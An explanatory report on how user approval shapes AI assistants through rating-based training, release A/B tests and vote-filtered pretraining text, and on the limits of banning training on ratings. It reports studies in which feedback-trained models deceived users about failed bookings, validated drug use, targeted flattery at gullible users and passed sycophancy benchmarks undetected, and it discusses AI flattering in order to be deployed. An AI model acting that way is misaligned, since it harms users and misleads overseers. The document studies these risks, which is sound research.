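# How engagement pressure can return after AI developers stop training on user ratings

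## How user approval reaches a language model, and what a ban on training with ratings would stop

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT consists of a language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, and the instructions and software that a company puts around it. Researchers call an assistant sycophantic if it tends to agree with, praise or validate users even when doing so is inaccurate or against their interests. One suspected cause is training on user ratings, the explicit judgments people make when they click a thumbs-up or choose between two answers. People often enjoy agreement, so training a model to earn good ratings may make it sycophantic. One proposed remedy is to ban that kind of training.

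Engagement means how often, how long or how intensively people use a product. Engagement pressure is any process that makes a model's behavior more common because it raises users' approval or use. Training on ratings is one such process, and releasing whichever version of a model test users liked best is another, though it involves no training. What a ban on training with ratings would stop therefore depends on where user approval influences the model as a company builds an assistant.

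### From raw text to a finished product

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three training stages that most modern language models share. In pretraining, developers feed the model a very large body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. Nobody rates anything at this stage, but the text can still contain user approval, for instance in conversations with earlier assistants.

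Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, and it learns to produce similar ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company takes these answers from human writers or from existing models. Answers from an existing model may pass on what that model learned from its own users.

Preference training comes next, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring process gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward usually combines several signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behavior, and whether users like the answer. User approval affects training directly through the last signal, and the size of the effect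 depends on how heavily the developer counts that signal relative to the others. Approval can also enter through the other signals, if the paid labelers or AI judges who score helpfulness tend to favor agreeable answers.

After training, the developer has to pick a version to release. OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, and has experienced staff talk with each candidate model. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side choices and usage with those of other users. Choosing a version this way determines which model the public gets, even though it doesn't change any model's weights.

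The released model also gets a system prompt, standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI edited this prompt on a Sunday night in April 2025 to tone down a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a day before it began restoring the older version. A company can also edit the prompt to make the model do more of what users enjoy.

Finally, once people are using the product, memory features carry facts from old conversations into new ones. Users stay or move to a competitor, and their clicks and conversations become data for the next update. OpenAI shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so what users liked about one version could influence the next within months.

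### Ratings, behavior and what OpenAI did with them

Developers can infer approval from more than a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, also lists whether a user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. These are behavioral signals, which are things a user does that a developer takes as approval, even though the user hasn't judged any particular answer.

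The line between explicit and implicit feedback is not always clear. Han and colleagues trained on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a message, and called them implicit feedback. But a user has to press and hold a message and pick the heart, which is about as explicit as a thumbs-up. Both hearts and thumbs-ups also correlate with return visits. Among users of Meta's assistant, a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, after the researchers controlled for how much people used the product that day. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5% higher odds. A developer who trains on hearts may therefore be loosely training for return visits.

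OpenAI has described user feedback as an ordinary part of its training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, written just after the April 2025 rollback, it said that it teaches models to apply its rules partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

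That December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), an article in the Wall Street Journal, described a second practice. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same question and recorded which one they preferred. Staff called the use of these choices in training "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person who worked on the model said this meant first training a model to have the same preferences as users, then training the assistant to get the highest score from it. The model trained in the first step is called a reward model. A later Journal story, carried by To Vima, confirmed that OpenAI used these choices to train updates to GPT-4o.

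Schechner and colleagues also explain why a company would want to do this. They found that early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals were hardly better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests, but people liked them far more than the company had expected, and daily use rose sharply. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them for later updates.

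### The case for a ban

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) supplied the main experimental argument against training on ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it talk with users simulated by other language models, which also estimated how satisfied each user would be. The conversations covered personal problems, travel and restaurant bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

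Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. When a simulated chef wondered about taking heroin to get through a restaurant critic's visit, the trained model replied that a small hit was a great idea. When a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, the model reported that the booking had gone through. Both answers earned good immediate ratings, and the training did not account for later consequences.

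In the first experiments, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win that user's approval. This is unrealistic for therapy-like conversations, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. So Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users gameable and began each conversation with a short user history, labeled "AI Memory", that described the user as either gullible or independent. The trained model gave ordinary, sensible advice to the independent users and harmful validation to the gullible ones. In response to two nearly identical messages from a man who had shouted at his kitchen staff and his wife, it praised the independent version of him for facing his anger and told the gullible version that his staff and family were to blame.

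To see why such a small group is enough, suppose that flattery raises a gameable user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. Flattering everybody then lowers the average rating by 0.96 points, while flattering only the 2% who are gameable raises it by 0.02. So as long as the conversation contains some clue to whether a user is gameable, training for ratings favors flattering only the gameable users, however rare they are. In further experiments, where half of the users were gameable, a difference in how people phrased their opening message was enough of a clue.

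The researchers then tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, the harmful behavior in therapy-like conversations barely declined. They also used a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to notice. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, because with 2% of users gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harm in place.

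Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the gameable preferences into the simulation, so their experiments show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. They also pointed out a difference between paid annotators and users that matters for any ban aimed specifically at user ratings. A model normally has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so it can exploit weaknesses that annotators share but cannot tailor its answers to one of them. It can tailor its answers to a user, because memory and conversation history give it information about that person.

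### What later work changed

In an experiment at Meta, Han and colleagues tested part of this argument on real users. They trained a reward model to predict Love reactions (hearts) and gave it no weight, a small weight or a larger one alongside their usual helpfulness and safety rewards. They then tested each version on at least a million user prompts. The larger weight produced 28% more hearts than no weight, and the small weight 9.7% more. The answers also became more cheerful. Because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat, the version with the larger weight began saying goodbye for no reason, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Han and colleagues did not look for targeting of vulnerable users, so their results support the general worry about training on ratings but are not evidence for or against the more alarming finding.

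A closer follow-up suggests that finding is conditional. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the same settings and trained 11 models of different sizes, with half of the simulated users gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gameable users much less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited them more (+0.81 and +0.72). Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and exploitation in the advice setting, presumably because it cued larger models to be cautious.

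The training method probably matters as well. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt at each step, so training could strengthen only what a model already tended to write. The earlier method selected the 10 best and 10 worst conversations out of 160, which makes a rare harmful answer much more likely to be reinforced. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited gameable users heavily in the therapy setting, so the protection seems to come from safety training rather than size. That protection is partial at best, and the study included no model above 14 billion parameters.

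An assistant can be quite sycophantic without any user having rated it. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each training stage in three open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These are research models with published training data, not consumer products trained on users' daily clicks, so the result does not rule out that the methods OpenAI used on GPT-4o made it more sycophantic.

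### The case against a ban

Ratings also give developers useful information. OpenAI defended its thumbs data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, such as a false answer or a misread question. Han and colleagues noticed that the answers users gave hearts to included factual ones they believed were correct. They also argued that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. If so, giving up ratings would replace the public's idea of a good answer with the company's.

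In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The winning answer was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The gap was 14.2 points when the user had made a correct factual claim, where agreeing is the right answer, and 23.4 points when the user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim. The votes therefore reward both accuracy and flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that developers should sort and reweight such data before training, which is a milder remedy than a ban.

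A defender of the ban can reply that a company may read ratings without training on them. OpenAI relied partly on user feedback to recognize, within two days, that the April update had gone wrong. Staff who see a cluster of thumbs-downs can look for the fault and fix it. That takes labor, whereas ratings are free to the provider and can go straight into training. Much of the objection is therefore about cost and speed, but not all of it, because an expert may never notice some of the faults that users want fixed, such as a stiff tone.

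### Two versions of the rule

What a ban stops depends on its wording. A narrow ban forbids training a language model on explicit user ratings. A wide ban also forbids training it on behavioral signals or with reward models built from either kind of user data.

| What a developer does | Narrow ban | Wide ban |
|---|---|---|
| Trains directly on thumbs or side-by-side choices | Forbidden | Forbidden |
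| Trains on scores from a reward model built from ratings | Open to dispute | Forbidden |
| Trains on continued chats or return visits, directly or through a reward model | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Trains on the judgments of paid labelers or AI judges | Allowed | Allowed |
| Uses ratings or usage to choose which model to release | Allowed | Allowed |
| Adjusts the system prompt or memory to suit users | Allowed | Allowed |

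The disputed case matters because it covers both LUPO, as staff described it, and Meta's Love reactions. In each, ratings trained a reward model that then trained the assistant, so a company could argue that its assistant never learned from a rating directly. The wide ban rules out that argument by naming reward models, but it does not cover a reward model that takes no part in training. Both bans therefore permit using a reward model to help decide which versions of an assistant to release, as Han and colleagues recommended doing alongside other checks. They found that their heart-predicting model, run on a fixed set of prompts, tracked the change in hearts across ten versions of the assistant almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95).

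Both bans are proposals, and the companies described above have done less. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and it later told the Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. But in December 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how researchers at Meta went somewhat further with a line of social chat models. They stopped using predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats as a direct reward, because the model learned to exploit biases in those predictions, but still used them as one of the scores for ranking sampled answers.

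## How strongly choosing among models can shape behavior without any training

Under both bans, a developer can still train several candidate models without user data, let users try them, and release the users' favorite. That choice can change the product's behavior, even in ways nobody tested for.

Suppose a developer trains eight candidate models with slightly different data and settings, and users tend to score the more sycophantic ones higher. If the developer chooses by user score alone, it will usually release a model that is more sycophantic than average, without intending to or knowing it.

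### The shift from a single release

The size of the shift depends on how closely sycophancy tracks the user score and on how far the winner stands out. Give each candidate a user score and a sycophancy score, and measure both from the candidates' average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). If both follow a bell curve, then for each candidate

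sycophancy = correlation × user score + remainder,

where the remainder averages zero and has nothing to do with the user score. The developer picks by user score alone, so the winner's remainder still averages zero. This leaves

expected shift in sycophancy = correlation × expected highest user score among n candidates.

The statisticians David and Galambos established this result, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) applies it to search algorithms. Plant breeders use the same idea. For example, *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* contains a version that predicts how choosing apples by instrument readings changes how crisp or sweet tasters find them.

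The highest of eight random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected shift in sycophancy is therefore about 0.71 standard deviations, which corresponds to the 76th percentile of candidates. But in roughly one release in five, the released model would still be less sycophantic than the typical candidate.

| Candidates | Expected highest user score | Shift in sycophancy if correlation is 0.2 | Shift if correlation is 0.5 |
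|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.41 | 1.03 |

The correlation matters more than the number of candidates, and the value of 0.5 is assumed, not measured. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, voters somewhat favored agreeable answers, which suggests a positive correlation, but they were comparing single answers rather than candidates for one release. If the most sycophantic candidates also made mistakes that annoyed users, the correlation could be negative, and picking the best-liked model would then make the product less sycophantic.

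Better evidence supports the general point that picking a model for one trait changes others. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made small random changes to language models' weights and tested 500 of the resulting versions on seven tasks, including math, coding and chemistry. The versions that improved most on one task often got worse at others, and this specialization was stronger in larger models. Gan and Isola didn't measure sycophancy or user approval.

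### Several releases in a row

Now suppose that each winner becomes the starting point for eight new candidates, which vary as much as the last eight did. The expected shifts add up, so sycophancy rises by about 3.6 standard deviations on average after five releases. Only about one in 5,000 candidates from the first round's distribution would be that sycophantic. Because random differences between rounds partly cancel out, the chance that sycophancy has risen at all also grows, from about 78% after one release to about 96% after five.

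The effect on users depends on how much the candidates differ. If the share of flattering answers has a standard deviation of one percentage point across candidates, five releases raise that share by about 3.6 points. If the standard deviation is five points, they raise it by about 18.

The sum also depends on new variation among the candidates. If their spread halves with every release, five releases add up to only 1.4 standard deviations, and further ones add almost nothing. Animal breeders run into the same limit when they select for size over many generations and the animals stop getting bigger.

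Noise in the user score also weakens selection, because some candidates win by luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, showed that when errors follow a bell curve, the winner's lead in measured score divides, on average, between real quality and noise in proportion to their variances. If noise and real differences in user approval have equal variance, half of that lead is luck. The correlation between sycophancy and the measured score then falls from 0.5 to 0.35, and the shift per release falls from 0.71 to 0.50. But companies with many users can reduce the noise by testing each candidate on more people. Testing on four times as many halves the random error.

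*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated repeated selection among models using a test that only partly tracks what matters. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value, and models that did well on the test left more copies in the next generation. When score and value were uncorrelated, about 35% of the beliefs in the final population were harmful ones that scored well. That share fell to zero with a perfect correlation, but at 0.8 some harmful beliefs could still become permanent, in numbers that varied between runs. Stronger selection mostly changed how fast the population settled and had little effect on its final makeup. Eicher invented the beliefs and their scores, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is among real models.

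### Choosing among answers

Researchers have studied selection most closely on a smaller scale, in best-of-n sampling. One model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, but the answers users get can change a great deal.

The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the new mix of answers matches the old one, and it grows as formerly rare answers become common. To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary answer is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n answers lands at position u with n × uⁿ⁻¹ times the ordinary probability. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers, or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, the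 average of log u is −1/n, so the result is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.2 for eight answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed 0.69, however many samples the developer draws. The formula is close to exact only when every answer is unlikely. They also proved that the answer selected from n samples beats an ordinary one at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 89% for eight samples. The same bounds apply to choosing among whole models if a developer's candidates resemble random draws from one development process.

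Gao and colleagues studied the effect of optimizing a language model's answers against a flawed score. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. Then they optimized the answers against a smaller model's score, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, because the answers increasingly exploited the smaller model's errors. If d is the square root of the divergence from the original language model, the large model's score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where α reflects the early gains and β reflects the damage from errors. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000.

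Selection can exploit a flawed score just as training can, if there are enough options to choose from. Reinforcement learning diverged far more from the original model than selection did for the same improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues therefore warned against using divergence to compare methods, since a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same problem in methods that train directly on preference data without a separate reward model.

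A developer choosing among eight candidate models is near the start of these curves, where selecting on a flawed score still does more good than harm. But if sycophancy and the score are positively correlated, choosing the higher-scoring model tends to increase sycophancy even when there are only two candidates.

### How much information a choice carries

Choosing one of k candidate models conveys at most log₂ k bits about what users like. With eight candidates, that is at most 3 bits per release, or 15 bits over five releases. A user's choice between two answers conveys at most 1 bit, but ChatGPT collected millions of those choices a day, so training on them can draw on millions of bits.

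*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) uses this kind of limit to bound how far selection can raise a quantity above its average. The bound is the standard deviation times the square root of twice the information used, measured in nats. Choosing among eight candidates uses at most three bits, or 2.08 nats, so it can raise sycophancy by at most about 2.04 standard deviations on average, whatever score the developer uses. If sycophancy follows a bell curve, the actual maximum is 1.42 standard deviations.

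The information limit also restricts which behaviors selection can produce. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, training taught a model to flatter the 2% of users who rewarded it and to give everyone else sensible advice. Choosing among eight candidates provides only three bits of information, which is too little to specify a rule like that. Selection can therefore produce this behavior only if one of the candidates already follows the rule.

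Even so, comparing 3 bits with millions exaggerates the gap between selection and training. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that the achievable improvement from preference data grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and that the permitted divergence caps it. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. They tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human raters. In their main experiment, the rule explained 99% of the variation in results, against 57% for a straight line. They concluded that optimizing against a reward model works much like picking the best of a series of random draws. Training's main remaining advantage is that it picks among answers to each prompt, which can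 differ widely, whereas a release decision picks among finished models that may be nearly alike.

Selection that uses only a few bits of information can also have a large effect if the candidates are varied enough. In another experiment, Gan and Isola generated 5,000 random versions of a model, kept the 50 that scored best on a task, and had them vote on each answer. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for models of up to 8 billion parameters, although part of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On some tasks the best version did decently by itself, and picking one version out of 5,000 takes only about 12 bits.

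No company could run a separate user test for each of 5,000 versions, but one could score them all with a reward model that predicts users' ratings, and both bans permit this.

### When developers read the results

The 3-bit limit assumes the development team learns only which candidate won. In practice, a team can also learn the winner's margin and which topics and users it did best with. Suppose the warmest candidate wins by a wide margin, mostly in conversations about relationships. The team can then write new training examples in that candidate's tone, and the next eight candidates will all be warmer. Far more than 3 bits of information about users' taste have then reached the new models' weights, even though the team has not trained on any ratings.

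The same problem arises in statistics when analysts keep returning to the same data. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017), a review of research on this problem, explains that limiting how much information the early stages of an analysis reveal also limits the bias that later stages can add. For model releases, the limit would hold only if the people who build the next candidates learned nothing from the test except which model won.

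Repeatedly testing and rebuilding models can come very close to training. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) fine-tuned language models by making random changes to the weights, scoring each changed version, moving the weights toward the changes that scored well, and repeating the process. If the scores came from users, a wide ban would clearly cover this. A developer who releases the variant users like best out of several random ones, then builds the next variants from it, is doing nearly the same thing, except that only the top variant affects the next round. But each step the developer takes is, on its own, only a choice between finished models.

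### Filtering by a test and training on it

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that selecting among models can differ in kind from training them, whereas the arguments so far treat selection as a weaker form of training. He imagined developers whose training ideas produce a good model only 10% of the time. They have a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail, but a small change to a bad model's weights would make it pass. If the developers train models to pass the test, the bad ones probably learn to pass while staying bad, so a model that passes is still good only about 10% of the time.

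If developers instead save the test for the end and discard every model that fails, the test stays informative because they haven't pushed any model toward passing it. Suppose 10 out of 100 models are good. If 9 of those pass, along with 9 of the 90 bad ones, then by Bayes' rule half of the models that pass are good.

MacDermott acknowledged that real developers use earlier test results to decide what to try next, rather than sampling blindly. But he thought the process still involved a lot of random trial, which is why overfitting to a held-out test is usually a smaller problem than overfitting to a training objective. A critic replied that training on a test can still be worthwhile if it makes good models more common. For example, if it raised their share from 10% to 60%, developers would do better than by filtering, even if they could no longer use the test to tell good models from bad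 ones.

Another objection was that good models might be much rarer and tests much worse. If 1% of models are good and a good model is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, filtering raises the share to 2%. MacDermott agreed that the outlook is bleak if good models are that rare or tests that poor, but he was arguing against the view that developers who detect a problem must either stop or train against the detector. He added that several decent tests could together work as well as one excellent test if they are independent. With 1% good models, one of his 90% tests raises the share to 8%, two raise it to 45%, and three to 88%.

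The same arithmetic works against users when the filter favors engagement. If 10% of candidates are markedly sycophantic and those are twice as likely as the others to pass a user test, 18% of the models that pass are sycophantic. If each new batch has the same share of sycophantic models as the group that passed the previous test, the odds that a passing model is sycophantic double each round, and after five rounds 78% are sycophantic. MacDermott's argument shows that filtering preserves whatever link exists between a test and a trait, so filtering helps users if the test detects sycophancy but harms them if sycophantic models are more likely to pass.

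A developer could use both kinds of filter. If a separate sycophancy test rejected 90% of the sycophantic candidates and passed 90% of the others, the 18% left after one user test would fall to about 2%, as long as nobody had trained the candidates to pass it.

### Training and release as one causal process

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which treats training and deployment choices together. It is a way to predict which cognitive patterns, the tendencies inside an AI that drive its behavior, will shape the AI that gets deployed. The method is to trace the consequences of the behavior each pattern produces and identify the patterns whose behavior leads to their own survival.

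Engagement pressure can favor a tendency to flatter in at least two ways. Users may rate a response highly because it flatters them, and training on those ratings strengthens the tendency. Flattery can also raise a candidate model's score in an A/B test, leading the developer to release that model. A ban on training with ratings blocks only the first of these.

The model also separates behavior from the motive behind it. A system might flatter people out of habit, because it seeks high scores, or because it wants to be deployed so it can gain power. All three kinds of system would behave alike in a test that rewards flattery, so a developer who released the winner couldn't tell from the test which kind it was. According to a later clarification, the model leaves out some influences on motives, such as an AI system's own reflection.

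Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had earlier found, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), that a selection step can bring out behavior that training alone does not. They simulated news recommenders that learned to predict each user's next click. A recommender can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience more predictable. When the researchers ran 20 recommenders side by side and regularly replaced the least accurate ones with copies of the most accurate, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the audience narrowed sooner to a single type of user.

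In a simpler game, programs trained to maximize only their immediate reward usually did so. With the same copying step added, many began to give up immediate reward for a larger one later, although the measure of success had not changed. Training continued between rounds of copying in these toy settings, so the results don't show that an occasional release decision would have the same effect. But a release test that counts return visits would also reward effects that appear only days after an answer.

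The two paths also affect each other. Training on ratings can make some candidates much more sycophantic than others, which gives a later user test more variation to select from. Banning such training might therefore weaken selection at release by making candidates more alike, but only if they don't come to differ in sycophancy for other reasons, such as their pretraining text or the people paid to grade their answers.

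## Pretraining text and model outputs that already reflect approval

Developers choose a model's pretraining text before the model has any users, but other people's approval may already have shaped that text. Some developers filter web pages by votes, or by how closely the pages resemble upvoted posts. The pages may also include chatbot answers that someone liked enough to publish. Developers also train new models on the outputs of older models that may have learned from ratings.

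### Filtering web text by votes

Developers collect more web text than anyone can read, so they rely on simple signs of quality. For GPT-2, its 2019 language model, OpenAI kept only pages linked in Reddit posts with a score, or karma, of at least 3. OpenAI's *gpt 2* describes the score as a rough sign that other users found the link interesting, educational or funny. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of text and used links posted up to December 2017.

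Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used votes less directly. They started with 240 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text and trained a small classifier to pick out the best pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier's training data. The examples of good text were top-voted answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and synthetic assistant answers from a collection called OpenHermes 2.5. Random web pages served as the contrast. The classifier scored every page by its resemblance to the good examples, so votes on a few answers influenced the choice among billions of pages that nobody had voted on.

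This filter is still in use. The dataset described in *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses the classifier. SmolLM3, one of the three open models that Yang and colleagues studied, was pretrained partly on text that the classifier selected. Many developers disclose little about their pretraining data, so outsiders often can't tell whether they use similar filters.

Upvotes don't necessarily favor sycophancy. A thumbs-up in a chat app comes from the person the model has just flattered or corrected, whereas votes on a Reddit answer come mostly from bystanders, who may enjoy seeing the person who asked corrected. On the forum "Am I the Asshole?", for example, the community often tells posters that they behaved badly. But bystanders may also upvote answers that match what they already believe, in which case votes favor text that flatters the voters.

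Yang and colleagues measured this with a direction in each model's internal activations that corresponds to agreeing with the user, scoring text by how strongly it activated that direction. In nearly 1,000 pairs of human replies, each pair responding to the same Reddit post, the reply that voters preferred scored higher about 52% of the time, barely more than chance. Pretraining text, including text chosen by the DataComp-LM filter, scored well below the data used for fine-tuning. The second comparison is weaker evidence because the scores also reflect differences in style between web pages and assistant answers.

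The filter may also respond more to format than to approval. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples and found that it rejected many informative, well-written pages. This is probably because news articles don't look like questions and answers. Such a filter could make a model more like an assistant without making it more flattering.

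Neither the narrow nor the wide ban covers this practice. Reddit users vote on links and human posts, not on a model's answers. The classifier resembles a reward model, but the wide ban applies only to reward models built from the ratings or behavior of a model's users.

### Chatbot answers that people publish

A user who likes a chatbot's answer may post it on a public forum, where a web crawler can collect it for the next model's pretraining text. If people mostly publish answers that pleased them, they filter the web's chatbot text by approval, much as a developer filters outputs with best-of-n sampling.

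We can only guess how strong this effect is. People also post chatbot answers to mock them or complain about them, and website owners publish a lot of generated text because it is cheap. A page criticizing a sycophantic answer might even teach a model that assistants shouldn't behave that way.

There is better evidence that text about AI can change how a model behaves as an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They asked each model, acting as an AI assistant, to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action in thousands of scenarios about deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and other risks. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%. Adding synthetic stories and articles about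 well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%, while adding a similar amount about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

On questions whose scenarios had no matching synthetic documents, the good examples still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad examples had no effect. The models also differed after identical fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model with the bad examples ended up better than the ordinary one, so a text's effect on the pretrained model doesn't always predict its effect on the finished assistant.

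Tice and colleagues wrote their documents to describe good or bad conduct, and sycophancy was only one of their topics. Their experiment makes it plausible that published flattery influences later models, but it doesn't measure that influence.

Whether either ban covers training on a popular chatbot answer depends on how the answer reaches the developer. If a company selects conversations with a thumbs-up from its own logs and fine-tunes a model on them, the narrow ban applies, because ratings decide what the model learns from. If a user copies the same answer to a public forum and a crawler finds it, neither ban applies. Only the wide ban would cover a company that trained on conversations because users had clicked a share button, because a click is a behavioral signal, not a rating.

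### Whether pretrained models are sycophantic

If pretraining text teaches sycophancy, models should show it before any fine-tuning. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by giving models a short biography of a user that included an opinion, then asking a question on the same subject. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Perez's team found large pretrained models already tended to agree with the user, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither created nor removed the tendency.

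In 2023 the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist ran one of these tests on OpenAI's base models, which have had only pretraining. *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports that davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and davinci-002 53.5%, both close to chance, and that rewording the prompt changed little. Only some of OpenAI's later, fine-tuned models showed a strong tendency to agree. A commenter suggested that Anthropic's models might not have been true base models, because the company may have already trained them to imitate a polite, helpful assistant.

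That can't be the whole explanation, since researchers at Google also found sycophancy in large base versions of the company's PaLM model. PaLM and the models Perez tested predate ChatGPT's public release, so published ChatGPT answers can't explain those results either. Yang and colleagues recently used a similar opinion test on three open base models, which agreed with the user 71% to 72% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for the finished versions.

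Yao and colleagues resolved part of the disagreement by separating two behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. First they put a claim before the question, such as "I think the answer is B." Every base model moved toward the claimed answer, and a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half as much effect as the professor's claim. Experts are also often right, so it makes sense to give their claims weight when predicting text, and this behavior need not come from anyone's approval.

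In the other test, the user responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, while the finished models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. Giving up correct answers looks much more like the sycophancy people complain about, and in these models it appeared during fine-tuning.

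Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found a less clear pattern across 741 versions of 30 open models. They wrote the assistant's first answer to a moral question themselves, then measured how much more often the model reversed that answer after the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Most models already yielded to pressure before fine-tuning. This result may differ from Yao's partly because a model may reverse an answer more readily when it didn't generate that answer itself.

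Huang and Cai found that at the end of OLMo 3 7B's first pretraining stage, a user's disagreement raised the chance that the model would reverse its answer by 24 percentage points. The effect grew to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on more selective data that included instructions and answers. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points during supervised fine-tuning. Huang and Cai couldn't isolate the cause because several parts of the training changed together.

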